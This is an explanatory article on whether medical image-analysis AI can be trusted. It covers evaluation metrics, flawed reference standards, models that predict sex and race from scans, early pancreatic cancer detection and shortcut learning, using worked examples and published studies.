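# Can image-analysis AI be trusted when it outperforms people and nobody can say what it sees?

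## What does it mean for an AI to outperform people at reading images without being understood?

Image-analysis AI is software that takes a digital picture and returns a judgement about it, usually a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to show a given thing. Medicine is among its main uses, and hospitals run such programs on X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and photographs of the back of the eye. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, began using a program called computer-assisted diagnosis on mammograms in the 1990s. Clinics adopted it quickly, but Scientific American's *Rise of Robot Radiologists* (2020) reports that some studies found more errors in clinics that used it than in those that did not.

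Deep learning, which builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules, has since overtaken those older programs. Some deep-learning systems now do better than most specialists at their own work. Others get information from an image that no specialist can, such as a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) recounts this and other surprising results. Nobody can fully say, in either case, which patterns in the image produce the answers.

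### How training works

For older image classifiers (programs that sort pictures into categories), an engineer who knew the subject chose which measurements mattered, such as the roundness of a spot or the sharpness of its edge, and wrote code to extract them. The computer then weighed only those measurements. With deep learning, engineers no longer choose the measurements by hand. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three pioneers of the method, describe how it works in a review for the journal *Nature*.

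The classifier is a neural network, which does simple arithmetic in layers. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a typical system may have hundreds of millions of them. An image enters as a grid of pixel values. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple function to the results (a common one turns every negative number into zero) and passes them to the next layer. The last layer produces a score, for instance 0.3 for "cancer".

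Before training, that score is useless. The builders have a label for the image, say "cancer", which they write as 1, and a formula turns the gap between 0.3 and 1 into an error. The program then calculates how a tiny increase in each weight would change the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this with a handful of images at a time until the average error stops falling. Finally, the builders run the network on a test set of images that played no part in the training. A common split is 80 per cent of the images for training, 10 per cent for choosing between versions of the model and 10 per cent for the final test (Montagnon, Cerny and colleagues, 2020, *Deep learning workflow in radiology*).

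Nothing in this loop refers to tumours or anatomy. People choose the images, the labels, the layout of the network and the error formula, but not the features, which are the measurable patterns that determine the score. The first layer typically responds to edges at particular angles, the next to small arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects. By the second-to-last layer, the scan has become a list of numbers, and the final layer multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Training keeps whatever lowers the error, whether it is a real sign of disease too faint for the eye or something that merely accompanies the disease in this particular set of images.

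### What the scores measure

For example, a model might score nine patients, four with cancer and five without. It gives the cancer patients scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the healthy ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The hospital flags every score above 0.5.

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that get a flag: three of four, or 75 per cent.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that correctly go without one: four of five, or 80 per cent.
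- AUC is the chance that a random cancer patient scores higher than a random healthy one. There are 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, and the cancer patient has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 raises sensitivity to 100 per cent and reduces specificity to 60 per cent. The AUC does not change, because it depends only on the ranking.

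None of the three measures depends on how rare the disease is, so they can easily mislead readers about how often a model's flags are right. Suppose a model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent, and one person in a hundred is ill. Among 1,000 people, it flags 9 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are not, so only about 8 per cent of its flags are right.

A score also depends on where it was measured. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) point out in *Deep Learning for AI* that machine learning theory has long assumed that test cases come from the same source as the training cases. In the real world they often do not, and performance tends to drop between laboratory and field. Such a difference is called distribution shift, and examples include different scanners, different patients, or a disease that has become more or less common. The usual way to find out how much a shift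 matters is external validation, which means testing the model on data from places or equipment not used in its training.

Scientific American reported that a pneumonia model from Mount Sinai in New York was more than 90 per cent accurate on the hospital's own X-rays but far less accurate on other hospitals', while a breast-cancer risk model from Massachusetts did equally well on 10,000 Swedish scans. More recently, *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist Assessment* (Hall, 2026) described an international study in which a prostate-cancer model reached an AUC of 0.89 in external validation.

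### Three things "outperform" can mean

An AI can outperform people in quite different ways, the most familiar being to do the experts' own task more accurately. In September 2026, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital in Hangzhou published DAMO RADAR, a model that checks abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions. According to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model and 26 radiologists from 14 institutions read the scans of the same 300 patients. On average, the model did better than 23 of the radiologists and slightly worse than three senior ones. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) notes that "superhuman" can mean better than the average person, the average expert, any human, or all of humanity together. RADAR meets the second definition but not the third, because those three radiologists did better.

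An AI can find things that experts miss and still be worse than them overall, if it makes different mistakes. *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026) gives DAMO's figures for two older models. One looks for pancreatic cancer on plain CT scans, which are taken without the injected dye that normally makes tumours stand out, so the lesions are very hard to see by eye. By August 2026, it had analysed more than 240,000 scans at a hospital in Ningbo and found 84 cancers, 43 of them early. The other analysed the scans of over 10,000 patients in two months and helped doctors find 15 liver metastases (tumours spread from elsewhere) that they had missed. These figures don't include the cancers that the models missed, so they can't be used to calculate sensitivity.

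AI can also predict things that experts never tried to read from the image, such as a person's sex from the retina or their risk of dying within twelve years from a chest X-ray. "Outperform" is an odd word here, because there is no human performance to beat. The predictions can often still be checked against an excellent reference standard, since the patient's sex is on file and in twelve years the patient has either died or not.

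### When the experts wrote the answer key

The reference standard is the answer a test counts as correct. Montagnon and colleagues list tissue examined under a microscope, follow-up examinations, another type of scan and the patient's later outcome as possible standards. Very often, however, the standard is a doctor's reading of the same image, which makes the claim that a model outperforms experts at their own task hard to support.

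Suppose three radiologists read a set of X-rays and their majority answer is used as the answer key. A model is then marked wrong if it finds a real tumour that all three missed, and marked right if it misses the tumour too. The highest possible score is perfect agreement with the panel, so no score can show that the model is better than the panel. The model can still agree with the panel more often than other radiologists do, which is easy to mistake for detecting more than they do.

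*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well a competent expert can be expected to score when a panel of experts disagrees. If a new expert sides with the majority as often as the panel's own members do, that expert's expected accuracy equals the panel's rate of agreement. When three out of five radiologists agree on each image, a competent sixth should score about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss, and the chance of getting at least 80 out of 100 such images right is under 2 in 100,000.

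A test of this idea used 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the answer key, and three others competed against AI models, including Google's Gemini 3, which has since been superseded. One task was to spot support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, scored by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. On images where all five radiologists agreed, the competing radiologists scored 0.98 and Gemini 0.76. Where the five split three to two, the competing radiologists scored 0.72 and Gemini 0.75. Only 50 images were in that last group, so Gemini's lead means little. The disappearance of the radiologists' large advantage matters more, because it shows that a weak reader can look like an expert when the answer key is close to arbitrary.

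Dentistry shows how common the practice is. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the root tips of teeth. In 33 the label was a human reading of the very image the model received, and in one more nobody could tell where it came from. What such a study calls sensitivity is the chance that the model agrees with the reader. To show how far that can lie from the chance of detecting the disease, they work through a scenario in which the model's output depends on the disease only through the reader's label:

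true sensitivity = (model's sensitivity against the reader × reader's sensitivity) + (1 − model's specificity against the reader) × (1 − reader's sensitivity)

The first term covers cases that the reader caught and the model repeats, and the second covers cases that the reader missed and the model flags by accident. Readers of a single digital dental X-ray caught 27 per cent of diseased roots when their readings were checked against tissue from cadavers. A model with a reported sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent would then detect about 26 per cent of the disease. Alkhattab and Bokhary do not offer this as an estimate for any real model. A model that uses signs the reader ignores would do better, and one that tends to miss the same disease as the reader could do slightly worse. Anyone claiming superior performance needs to know which kind of model they have, and scores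 against the reader's labels cannot show this.

An AI can also score lower when it is tested against an independent standard. One family of commercial dental software had a sensitivity of 92.3 per cent when the standard was two people's readings of the same X-rays. In another study, where the standard was three-dimensional scans that specialists read blind, the software's sensitivity was 47.9 per cent and clinicians' was 65.3 per cent. The first study covered only 60 teeth and the two studies differed in other ways, so the choice of standard may not explain the whole drop.

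Whether AI appears to help people can depend on the labels used to score them. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 secondary-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis with and without a deliberately imperfect model. Scored against labels from the same public collection that supplied the model's training labels, the students improved from 60.4 to 65.3 per cent with its help. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees then called 23 of the images indeterminate. Scored against the panel's labels for the other 27, the students improved from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent, which could be chance. However, any effect is harder to detect with fewer images, and the panel's members agreed only modestly with one another, so their labels are not clearly more accurate than the original ones.

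*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) offers a statistical method for bounding the probability that a model beats the average human annotator when the true answers are unknown. This is only a partial solution, because the method was demonstrated on language tasks and the average annotator is a low bar in medicine. It is more reliable to get the true answers from a source other than the image.

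Checking whether a radiologist or an AI read a screening mammogram correctly can mean waiting to see whether the woman is diagnosed with cancer. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, the researchers compared radiologists and AI using cancers diagnosed within 12, 24, 36 or 48 months, to find a period that favoured neither. A short wait can favour the radiologists, because their suspicion sends a woman for a biopsy, and a cancer they missed may not have been diagnosed yet. A long wait includes cancers that may not have existed on the day of the scan.

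### Opaque, secret, trusted

A model is opaque when people cannot explain its outputs in terms they understand, even if they can inspect its code and weights. RADAR's makers have released both, so any hospital can look up every number in the model, but a doctor still cannot tell from those numbers why one liver scored high and another low. Glocker and colleagues explain that the features feeding a network's final layer have no readable meaning, so one cannot simply check whether the model uses, say, a patient's race.

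Secrecy is a separate obstacle from opacity. A company may keep its methods as a trade secret, and a court order or an open licence can end that secrecy, but neither would make an opaque system easier to understand. A secret checklist of five questions, by contrast, would be understandable to anyone who obtained it.

Regina Barzilay, the computer scientist behind the Massachusetts breast-cancer model, told Scientific American that if there were a convenient, describable pattern, people would already be using it. This implies that a model that outperforms people more or less has to use patterns nobody can describe. That seems a little too strong, since people can also miss a describable pattern because they had no reason to look for it.

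People can rely on a system without having grounds to trust it. The head of Aidoc, a company whose software moves urgent CT scans to the front of the queue, said in the same article that doctors start out sceptical and after two months are "very trusting". Habit could produce that reliance whether or not the software was any good. Warranted trust is reliance backed by good evidence that the system will perform its task in the conditions where it is used. A hospital whose scanners and patients match those in the validation study may have that evidence, while another hospital with the same product may not. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether a record of correct answers can be enough evidence.

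### When the doctor and the machine disagree

When a radiologist uses such a system and its answer matches hers, she does what she would have done anyway. When its answer differs, she goes back to the image, but if the system is better because it uses patterns she cannot see, looking again will not show her which answer is right. Overruling the system would give up its advantage, but if she defers to it, she can no longer catch its mistakes. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) make the general point in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that once models surpass people, human judgement is a poor substitute for the truth, and it may be impossible to evaluate whether a decision is correct.

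As stated, the dilemma is slightly exaggerated. Agreement between the model and a radiologist has some value, if only as reassurance, and a second look resolves many disagreements, because a spot that a tired radiologist missed can be obvious once it is marked. In RADAR's tests, radiologists who had the model's prompts caught about 10 per cent more disease and spent 30.7 per cent less time on each case.

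The dilemma is most serious when showing a radiologist where to look does not help her see what the model found. The pancreatic model has a reported specificity of 99.9 per cent. If that held in Ningbo, 240,000 scans would have produced around 240 false alarms beside the 84 cancers. A radiologist who saw nothing on any of the flagged scans and reported them all as clear would have been right roughly three times out of four, but would have sent 84 people home with cancer. To do better, she needs more than the plain scan, such as an image with dye, a biopsy, or time. These cost money and some of them do harm, so how many flags deserve one depends on how often the flags are right, which she cannot tell from the image either.

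## What have AI systems found in images that experts cannot see?

Researchers have found that a photograph of the retina contains information about the patient's sex, that an X-ray contains information about self-reported race, and that a CT scan can contain signs of pancreatic cancer more than a year before the diagnosis. They found this by checking models' predictions against records and later diagnoses. They understand some of these patterns much better than others.

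### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Eye doctors have examined the retina since the mid-nineteenth century. A photograph of it shows the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye; the blood vessels that spread out from the disc; and the macula, the area used for central vision, which has a small pit called the fovea at its center. None of these features had given doctors a way to tell a man's eye from a woman's.

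Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, were studying the risk of heart disease when they trained networks on nearly 1.8 million retinal photographs of 284,335 people. The photographs came from the UK Biobank research project and from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The labels came from records and measurements, not from doctors' readings of the photographs. The team tested the networks on 12,026 other people from the Biobank and 999 from EyePACS. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.97 in both groups. In the Biobank group, the age estimates were off by an average of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age for everyone.

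The other predictions were much weaker. The AUC for smoking was 0.71, and estimates of long-term blood sugar were barely better than guessing the average. For heart attacks and similar events within five years, the AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. Adding the network's prediction to SCORE left the AUC at 0.72. Perhaps the network mostly recovered risk factors that doctors already record, such as age and blood pressure, but it is hard to be sure because the test group had only 105 heart attacks and similar events.

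Both test groups came from the same sources as the training images, so the 0.97 for sex does not show how well the method works on images from other sources. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. Their team of clinicians used a Google tool that requires no programming to train a network on 173,819 Biobank photographs. The network achieved an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5 per cent on later Biobank photographs. Accuracy fell to 78.6 per cent on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which came from a different camera and from older patients, many with eye disease.

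Most of that drop came from diseased eyes. The model was right 85.4 per cent of the time when the fovea was healthy, which is close to its Biobank score, but only 69.4 per cent of the time when disease affected the fovea. Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea matters to the prediction. That is plausible, but an eye with a diseased fovea may well differ elsewhere too.

They also ran the model on 714 Biobank photographs that specialists had set aside as too poor to grade, and it was still right 77 per cent of the time. The suggested reason is that the model picks up faint differences in brightness from pixel to pixel.

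Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) found a limit to this in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*. They used 135,667 images from a university clinic in Bern, regardless of disease, image quality or the part of the retina in view, and the AUC for predicting sex was only 0.80. In a random sample of 260 predictions, the model was right 145 times and wrong 61 times when the optic disc and macula were visible. When they were not, it was right 25 times and wrong 29 times, which is no better than chance. This is probably compatible with the earlier result, because the optic disc is still present in a blurred photograph of it but is missing from photographs of other parts of the retina, however sharp.

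So researchers know roughly where the information is and have candidates for what it is. Munk and colleagues cite earlier work showing that men have a smaller fovea and a thicker retina on average. Korot and colleagues describe an older study that used hand measurements of the angles and paths of blood vessels to predict sex with an AUC of 0.78, though on just 111 images. Nobody knows how a network gets from there to 0.97. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* that ophthalmologists shown such photographs guess sex no better than chance.

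### Race from X-rays and CT scans

The result on race is stranger, because race is not obviously something an X-ray could show. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three large collections of chest X-rays and smaller sets of other images. They treat race as a social category that people often confuse with genetic ancestry. The AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and from 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT, and was 0.81 on mammograms.

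The models also worked in hospitals that had supplied none of their training images. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, reports that a model trained on X-rays from Boston reached 0.97 for identifying Black patients at Stanford. An earlier study by another group reached only 0.66, but it had 1,296 X-rays and a wide margin of error.

Radiologists widely believe that they cannot do this themselves, according to the 2022 paper. That belief is weaker evidence than a measured score like the ophthalmologists', but no radiologist seems to have claimed otherwise.

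Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the cue. They first tested how well they could predict race without the image, from facts about the patient that an image might reveal.

| Input | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
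| X-rays | 0.91 to 0.99 |

None of the factors in the upper part of the table is nearly as predictive as the images. The team also used the images to test two of these factors, body mass and disease, as explanations. The AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.99 among patients of similar body mass, and between 0.91 and 0.95 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease.

Bone density was another possible explanation, because earlier research had found it to be higher on average in Black patients. Bone is the brightest thing on an X-ray, so the researchers capped pixel brightness at 60 per cent of full intensity, which flattens the differences within bone, and trained new models on the altered images. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 on one collection and 0.945 on another.

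The researchers next tested where in the image the information was. They divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Blacking out any one square made almost no difference, with an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 in the preprint whichever square was missing. They then trained models on a single square, enlarged to full size. In the published paper, they describe the results as almost identical to those from the whole image in most cases. This somewhat overstates the similarity, since a square from the top row gave an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88, one from the middle row about 0.81, and the one at the bottom centre 0.60.

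They also made heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and covered up the marked areas. Covering them lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. Models did best on the whole image, worse when the lungs were hidden, and worst when only the lungs were shown.

The most surprising results come from experiments in which Gichoya and colleagues trained and tested models on filtered X-rays. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry the large shapes to fine ones that carry edges and texture. A low-pass filter keeps the broad patterns and blurs the image. A high-pass filter keeps the fine patterns and, at strong settings, leaves what looks like a blank grey rectangle. The models still performed well on low-pass images until the blurring was severe. They also performed well on high-pass images filtered well past the point where, according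 to the preprint, the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray.

Shrinking the images had a similar result. The AUC was above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels and better than chance even at 4 by 4, which is sixteen grey squares.

For the filters, the shrunken images and the bone test, the researchers trained a new model on each altered version. A good score therefore shows that the altered images still contain enough information to predict race, but not that the original model ignored what the researchers had removed. If an image contains five clues, any one of which is enough, removing them one at a time will never lower the score much, and each will seem unimportant. The experiments do rule out an explanation that depends on a single clue, and the last patient-data row of the table makes a simple mixture of the obvious clues an unlikely explanation.

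### Part of the answer is how the X-ray was taken

Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that Burns and colleagues predicted race in 2023 using only a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. Such a count contains no shapes, so anatomy in the ordinary sense cannot be the only source of information about race.

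The other finding, from Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), is that part of the signal comes from how staff take the picture, including the view. The beam usually enters through the back if the patient can stand, but staff often X-ray patients in bed with a portable machine, and the beam then enters through the front. This changes the apparent size of the heart and much else in the image. If one racial group has more bedside X-rays than another, the view becomes a clue to race without revealing anything about the body.

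Gichoya and colleagues had considered this kind of explanation and thought it insufficient. In two of their collections, every patient went through the same process at the same site, "presumably independently of race", and models trained on a single make of equipment did just as well. Lotter's result undermines the assumption that the process was independent of race. It also weakens the argument from external validation, because if hospitals share a habit, such as taking bedside X-rays of the sickest patients, a model that relied on it in Boston would still work at Stanford.

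The settings also matter in practice. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lotter narrowed a racial gap in missed diagnoses by choosing a separate cut-off score for each view.

Sutariya and Petersen tried to remove the information about race before training. They took a network trained to find disease, froze it, and measured how well race could be predicted from its internal numbers. The AUC was about 0.64, and 0.62 on X-rays from a second hospital. These figures are much lower than Gichoya's because nobody had trained the network to recognise race. They then repeated the experiment with X-rays cropped to a box around the lungs. This changed nothing at the first hospital, but at the second the AUC for race fell to 0.59 while the AUC for disease hardly moved, from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs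 and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.57, but also lowered the AUC for disease to 0.70. Adjusting the contrast had no real effect.

Some of the information therefore lies outside the lungs, and some reflects how the image was taken more than the patient. Much is still unexplained. The chest X-ray view cannot account for the results on mammograms and CT, although those scans have their own settings. Cropping removed only a small part of the signal. Whether disease models use race in their diagnoses is a separate question, because a network can contain information that never affects its output.

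### Cancer in a pancreas that looks normal

Predicting a patient's sex or race from a scan has no medical use because both are already in the file, but an early warning of pancreatic cancer would be useful. Most patients learn that they have the disease after it has spread. The model that found 84 cancers in Ningbo is designed to detect tumours that already exist. In April 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic published REDMOD, a model designed to find the disease before a tumour is visible, in the journal *Gut*.

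The team collected CT scans of 219 people who were later diagnosed with the most common form of pancreatic cancer. Radiologists had found nothing suspicious on any of the scans. According to BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, 87 of the scans dated from 3 to 12 months before the diagnosis, 76 from one to two years before, and 56 from more than two years before. The team compared these with scans of 1,243 people who had not developed the disease up to three years later. They trained the model on 969 of the scans and tested it on the other 493.

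ScienceAlert reports that REDMOD flagged 46 of the 63 cancer patients in the test, a sensitivity of 73 per cent, and 81 of the 430 others, a specificity of 81 per cent. Two specialist radiologists who read the scans without knowing the outcomes had an average sensitivity of 39 per cent. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, sensitivity was 68 per cent for the model and 23 per cent for the radiologists, but these figures are based on very few patients. The model's specificity was again about 81 per cent in 539 patients from several hospitals, and 87.5 per cent in a public set of 80 scans. Those two checks measured only false alarms, so they do not show whether the model would catch as many cancers elsewhere.

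The headline comparison of sensitivity, 73 per cent against 39, exaggerates REDMOD's advantage over the radiologists. Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* reports that the radiologists' specificity was 92 per cent, so they raised false alarms on 8 per cent of healthy people, compared with 19 per cent for REDMOD. Anyone can catch more cancers by flagging more scans. If the radiologists had flagged extra scans at random until they matched REDMOD's false alarm rate, their sensitivity would have risen to about 46 per cent. They would presumably have done better by flagging their next most suspicious scans instead. Part of the gap would probably remain, but "nearly double", the phrase in most of the coverage, is too strong.

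The two radiologists who looked again flagged 39 per cent of these cancers, about five times the rate at which they flagged healthy people, even though the researchers describe the cancers as "visually occult". GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* explains this as showing no discernible mass even when an expert looks again. The radiologists may have noticed indirect signs, or been more alert because they knew it was a test. Either way, people can see some of what REDMOD detects, though with difficulty.

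The model's own score, an AUC of 0.82, also calls for some caution. An earlier model from Mukherjee and colleagues had reached 0.98 on scans from the same period before diagnosis, according to the review *Personalized Medical Approach in Gastrointestinal Surgical Oncology*. The difference must lie in the patients, the scans or the models, because AUC does not depend on the share of cancers in the test set, which was smaller in the new study. The lower figure is the better guide because it comes from the larger and more realistic study.

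REDMOD is opaque in a different way from the networks that recognise sex and race. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* describes the steps. A neural network first traces the outline of the pancreas. The program then computes 968 measurements inside it, each with a formula that people wrote in advance. A typical measurement is how often two neighbouring points have the same brightness. The researchers kept the 40 measurements that were most closely related to later cancer and overlapped least with one another. About 90 per cent of the 40 came from versions of the scan that a filter had split into coarse and fine detail. Without that filtering, the AUC was 0.74.

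Finally, two kinds of statistical model turn the 40 numbers into a risk score. One is a weighted sum, and the other is a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. A researcher can therefore look up exactly what went into a score, which is impossible for the retinal networks. But nobody can follow 40 texture values through all those trees and say what is wrong with the pancreas. Mayo's researchers believe the measurements reflect early changes in the tissue. They are still investigating whether the signal comes from the place where the tumour later grows, according to Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026). If it does, their belief will be much more convincing. A trial in high-risk patients is under way, and how useful a flag would be in screening depends heavily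 on how rare the disease is.

### Why a network can succeed where eyes fail

A radiologist looks for signs, such as a mass or a widened duct, that mean something on their own. A network can also use cues that mean almost nothing on their own, provided there are enough of them. Suppose some measurement of the retina follows a bell curve in both sexes, and the average for men is higher by a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). The two curves overlap almost completely, and the AUC for that one cue is 0.56. If there are *n* such cues, all independent of one another, the AUC for their sum is

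AUC = Φ(*d* × √*n* / √2)

where *d* is the gap between the groups in standard deviations, here 0.2, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With 100 cues the AUC is 0.92, and with 180 it is 0.97. Nobody could keep track of 180 slight tendencies by eye and give each its proper weight, but a weighted sum is exactly what each layer of a network computes.

The sum of the 100 cues has an AUC of 0.92 if the cues are independent, but only 0.67 if each pair has a correlation as small as 0.1. So it made sense for REDMOD's builders to pick measurements that overlap little.

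By the same arithmetic, the three top squares of the X-ray in the race experiments would together give an AUC of about 0.98 if they were independent cues, but models given eight of the nine squares reached only 0.91. The squares must therefore contain largely the same information. This fits a difference in overall brightness or texture better than a collection of separate anatomical signs, but it doesn't show whether the difference comes from the patient or the X-ray machine.

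Networks also detect differences in brightness that are too small to see. A CT scan records thousands of shades of grey, and a screen shows only part of that range at a time, while a program can use every value. A program can also average over many pixels, which reduces random error. If each pixel in a region of 10,000 varies at random by about 10 shades, the error in the region's average is 10 divided by √10,000, or a tenth of a shade. A computer can therefore reliably measure a difference of a single shade, which no eye would notice. In real images neighbouring pixels vary together, so the gain is smaller but still large. This would help explain how a model can recognise sex in photographs too poor to grade and race in what looks like a grey rectangle. The same sensitivity extends to the scanner's settings, as Lotter found.

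The labels used in training matter as much as the model's calculations. If Mukherjee and colleagues had trained REDMOD on radiologists' readings, all 219 early cancer scans would have been labelled "normal", and training would have penalized the model for flagging them. Because the labels came from later diagnoses, the model could learn signs that no expert had noticed.

Finding such patterns takes many examples. In the studies of sex recognition that Delavari and colleagues list, a model trained on about 1.8 million images reached an AUC of 0.97, one trained on 174,000 reached 0.93, and one trained on 3,306 reached 0.73. The trend is rough because the studies used different patients and networks, and Delavari's own model reached 0.75 with only 2,071 images, all of diabetic eyes.

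Experts rarely get this kind of training. A radiologist who reads a pancreas as normal seldom learns what happened to the patient three years later, and no ophthalmologist has guessed patients' sex from a million retinal images and been told the answer each time. Some apparent limits of human eyesight may just reflect a lack of practice, and researchers have since tried to teach ophthalmologists to tell men's retinas from women's.

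## How can an accurate prediction rest on the wrong thing?

Deep networks can combine hundreds of faint cues, and some of those cues may have nothing to do with the patient's body. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients on one particular machine, any trace of that machine in the picture predicts disease, and the network will learn to use it. This is called a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the data at hand but has no stable connection with what the model should detect. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, lists several known cases, including models that used a drain in the chest as a sign of a collapsed lung. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do sums but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

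Shortcut learning is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model memorises its training images and fails on new ones. Testing the model on new images exposes overfitting, but it does not expose a shortcut if those images come from the same hospitals and contain the same misleading pattern.

### A model that recognises only the hospital

Suppose two hospitals, A and B, each contribute X-rays from 1,000 patients. Hospital A takes severe cases, and 400 of its patients have the disease, compared with only 50 at hospital B. A network learns to tell which hospital an X-ray came from, perhaps by the lettering in the corner, but nothing about the disease. It gives every X-ray from A a score of 0.40 and every X-ray from B a score of 0.05.

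With 450 sick patients and 1,550 healthy ones, there are 697,500 pairs to compare for the AUC, and a tie counts as half.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Sick patient's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sick at A, healthy at B | 380,000 | Higher |
| Both at A | 240,000 | Equal |
| Both at B | 47,500 | Equal |
| Sick at B, healthy at A | 30,000 | Lower |

The pooled AUC is therefore (380,000 + 287,500 ÷ 2) ÷ 697,500, or about 0.75. Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The model is useless to the doctors at both hospitals because it only identifies the hospital, which they already know.

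Ordinary checks would not reveal the problem. If the builders set aside a random tenth of the images for testing, the test set would have the same mix of hospitals and give about the same AUC. The scores are even correct as probabilities, because 40 per cent of the patients who score 0.40 are ill. At a third hospital with lettering like A's, the model would give every patient 0.40, however many of them were ill.

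Real models usually mix a shortcut with some genuine signs of disease. If those signs alone gave an AUC of 0.70 at each hospital, and the model combined them optimally with the identity of the hospital, the pooled AUC would be about 0.83 (assuming the scores follow bell curves). Researchers who saw only the 0.83 could not tell how much of it came from signs of disease.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

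Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented a real case very close to this example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, many of them too unstable to leave the ward, and its pneumonia label also covered cases in which the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

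The team trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together. On new X-rays, its AUC was 0.931 for the two hospitals pooled, 0.805 for Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 for the NIH alone. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled X-rays.

The network scored 0.815 in Indiana, about as well as it had done within Mount Sinai. This suggests that the drop from 0.931 was not a loss of skill at a new hospital, because the 0.931 had not measured how well the network read lungs.

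To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues made five groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every group, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied. They trained a network on each group.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
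|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal at the training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. The more that knowing the hospital helped predict pneumonia, the better the network scored at the training hospitals, but its Indiana scores didn't improve. They seem to have fallen, perhaps because the network relied on the shortcut in place of some genuine signs of disease. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, though, so the decline could be chance. The gaps between the two columns in the unbalanced groups are too large to be chance.

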